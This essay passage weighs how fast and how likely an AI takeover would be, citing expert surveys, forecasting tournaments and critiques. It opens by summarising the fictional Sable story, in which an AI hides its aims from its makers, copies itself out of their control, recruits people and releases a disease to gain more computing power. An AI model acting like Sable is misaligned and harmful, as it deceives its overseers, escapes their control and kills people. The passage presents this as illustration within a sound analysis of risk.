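Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who have long advocated halting advanced AI development, tell a different story in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). A company called Galvanic lets its new model, Sable, work on difficult mathematics overnight, using 200,000 chips for 16 hours. Sable realises that it wants things its makers would not want, and begins to plan. The book gives few dates after that.

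| Step | Time in the story | What makes it fast |
|---|---|---|
| Sable plans how to hide its aims and get free | One night | A new technique makes one AI much more capable when it uses many chips at once |
| It copies itself elsewhere, gets money and recruits people | No fixed dates | Nobody traces the copies or understands what they are doing |
| It spreads a disease that causes cancer, and people give it more computers to look for cures | No fixed dates | People respond to the disaster by relying more on AI |
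| It makes itself far smarter and builds microscopic machines that replace human industry | No fixed dates | A superintelligence needs few experiments to develop new technology |

At two copies per chip, as estimated earlier, 400,000 copies of Sable would do 6.4 million hours of thinking that night, or about 3,200 human working years. But none of the copies could run a laboratory experiment or see how a person reacted to an email. So Sable might have an excellent plan for the first few days, but its plan for the following year would rest on many untested guesses.

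Alexander, who helped to write *AI 2027*, complained in a review of the book that the new technique works like a plot device. He thinks it more likely that many competing AIs will improve gradually over years, and the technique lets Yudkowsky and Soares replace this with a single AI that becomes dangerous overnight. Clara Collier, reviewing the book in the magazine *Asterisk*, objected that its argument depends on a sudden jump in ability, which the book hardly defends. This matters for timing because gradual progress would give people weaker AIs to catch and learn from first.

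Yudkowsky and Soares say their story is only an illustration, and that someone playing chess against Stockfish can be sure of losing without knowing which moves will beat them. The analogy is reasonable once the AI is strong enough and has enough resources, but it doesn't tell us how long winning would take. Even Sable, the AI in their story, needs people to run power stations and laboratories until its own machines can take over, and the book makes this plausible mainly by leaving out the dates.

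### What researchers and forecasters expect

Few surveys ask about a takeover within a fixed period. The largest survey of AI researchers, from 2023, asked how likely future advances in AI were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", but set no deadline. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, reports that the 1,321 people who answered gave a median of 5 percent and a mean of 16.2 percent. The middle 90 percent of answers ranged from 0 to 70 percent.

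The same survey asked other researchers how likely the same outcome was to result from "human inability to control future advanced AI systems", which is closer to a takeover. Their median answer was 10 percent. The answer to this narrower question should not be higher, since losing control is only one way AI could cause such an outcome. The researchers' numbers therefore seem to depend a good deal on what the question brings to mind.

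The choice of people matters even more. When organisers put almost the same question to the audience of a Harvard event on AI risk, the mean was 50.5 percent before the event had even started, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). People who come to such an event are likely to be worried already. (Kauk asked 241 language models too, and their median was 10 percent. Their agreement is weak evidence, because they have probably read the surveys.)

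The newest large panel gives much lower numbers, but for a different outcome. In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts about an AI-related catastrophe in which more than 10 percent of humanity would die within five years. It asked them to suppose that AI progress up to 2030 was either slow or rapid. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant. In the rapid one, it can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical work. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports these medians:

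| AI progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The 5 percent figure is probably the best published guide to the twenty years after AI matches the best humans, because in the rapid scenario AI reaches that level in about 2030. The figure is imperfect because some of the catastrophes experts had in mind would come from accidents or from people misusing AI, and because an AI might take over without killing so many people. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, guesses that a takeover would kill about half of the people alive, averaged over the ways it might happen.

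The experts thought people were considerably more likely to lose power to other people than to AI. They gave roughly a 25 percent chance that two of today's eight largest democracies would become authoritarian by 2040 if AI progress is rapid.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports higher numbers over a much shorter period. In late 2025, its panel of 272 experts put the chance of catastrophic harm from misaligned AI by 2030 at about 17 percent if governments and companies carried on as usual, and 9 percent if they took practical, affordable precautions. But a loss of more than $100 billion, which a single hurricane can cause, could count as catastrophic, so the panel's 9 percent and the institute's 1 percent could both be right.

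Some people who work on AI safety do give numbers for takeover itself, and theirs are far higher. Buck Shlegeris, who runs the research organisation Redwood Research, puts the chance of an AI takeover within ten years at about 35 percent. Like most people who publish such estimates, he chose his career partly because he takes the danger seriously, so the average of their estimates can't represent expert opinion as a whole.

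### Why the numbers differ so much

More discussion has not brought the two sides much closer. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. The worried group, all experts on AI or related risks, put the chance of AI causing an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20 percent. The sceptics, mainly "superforecasters" with excellent records in forecasting tournaments, put it at 0.12 percent. The two groups spent weeks on the project and could summarise each other's arguments well, but their forecasts hardly changed.

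The two groups disagreed much less about the distant future. Over the next thousand years, the sceptics' median chance of some very bad outcome from AI was about 30 percent, compared with about 40 percent for the worried group. The sceptics accepted that AI might eventually be harmful or hard to control, but they thought that large changes usually take much longer than enthusiasts expect and that people would have time to adapt. They considered twenty years a short time, while the worried group thought AI could do centuries of research in that period.

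Past accuracy doesn't settle which group to believe. Superforecasters and experts also took part in an earlier tournament in 2022, in which the superforecasters gave AI a 0.01 percent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, according to *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the two groups were about equally accurate on 38 questions from that tournament with answers by mid-2025. Even if one group had been more accurate, forecasts about the next three years are a weak test of judgement about an event that has never happened.

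Forecasters disagree partly because they expect advanced AI at different times. The institute's median expert expects that if most of the experts agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists, they will do so by 2050. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines artificial general intelligence as an affordable AI that outperforms 90 percent of professionals on nearly all non-physical tasks. Someone who doesn't expect such an AI until 2050 will naturally think a takeover by then very unlikely, even if they expect a takeover soon afterwards. Epoch AI describes a group of mostly junior forecasters, half of whom expected AI to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Three-quarters of the group gave more than a 10 percent chance of an outcome as bad as extinction.

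But the starting date can't explain all of the disagreement, since the institute's median was still only 5 percent when it told experts to assume rapid progress. Much of the rest is about how far AI would speed up its own development. METR (2025) asked experts and superforecasters to suppose that AI had beaten human researchers at open-ended projects lasting a month. Even then, the experts' median probability of a threefold acceleration in AI progress was only 20.5 percent, and the superforecasters' was 18 percent. METR's later estimate that Anthropic's progress has already doubled should make a threefold acceleration more likely, but it doesn't show what the effect on factories and armies would be.

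People also disagree about what AI is. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts and found two broad camps, one that sees AI as a tool people can control and one that sees it as an agent they may be unable to control. Only 21 percent of the experts had heard of instrumental convergence, and the least worried tended to know the least about such ideas. That doesn't prove the least worried wrong, because people who already worry about AI are more likely to read about the reasons for worrying.

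In the institute's 2026 survey, some forecasters expected smaller disasters to come first and lead governments to adopt protective rules before anything could kill a tenth of humanity, while others thought that fast progress would leave too little time. The median expert gave a 50 percent chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict an AI's initial release on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the American government suspended foreigners' access to two of Anthropic's models, but this didn't count as restricting an initial release because Anthropic had already released them.
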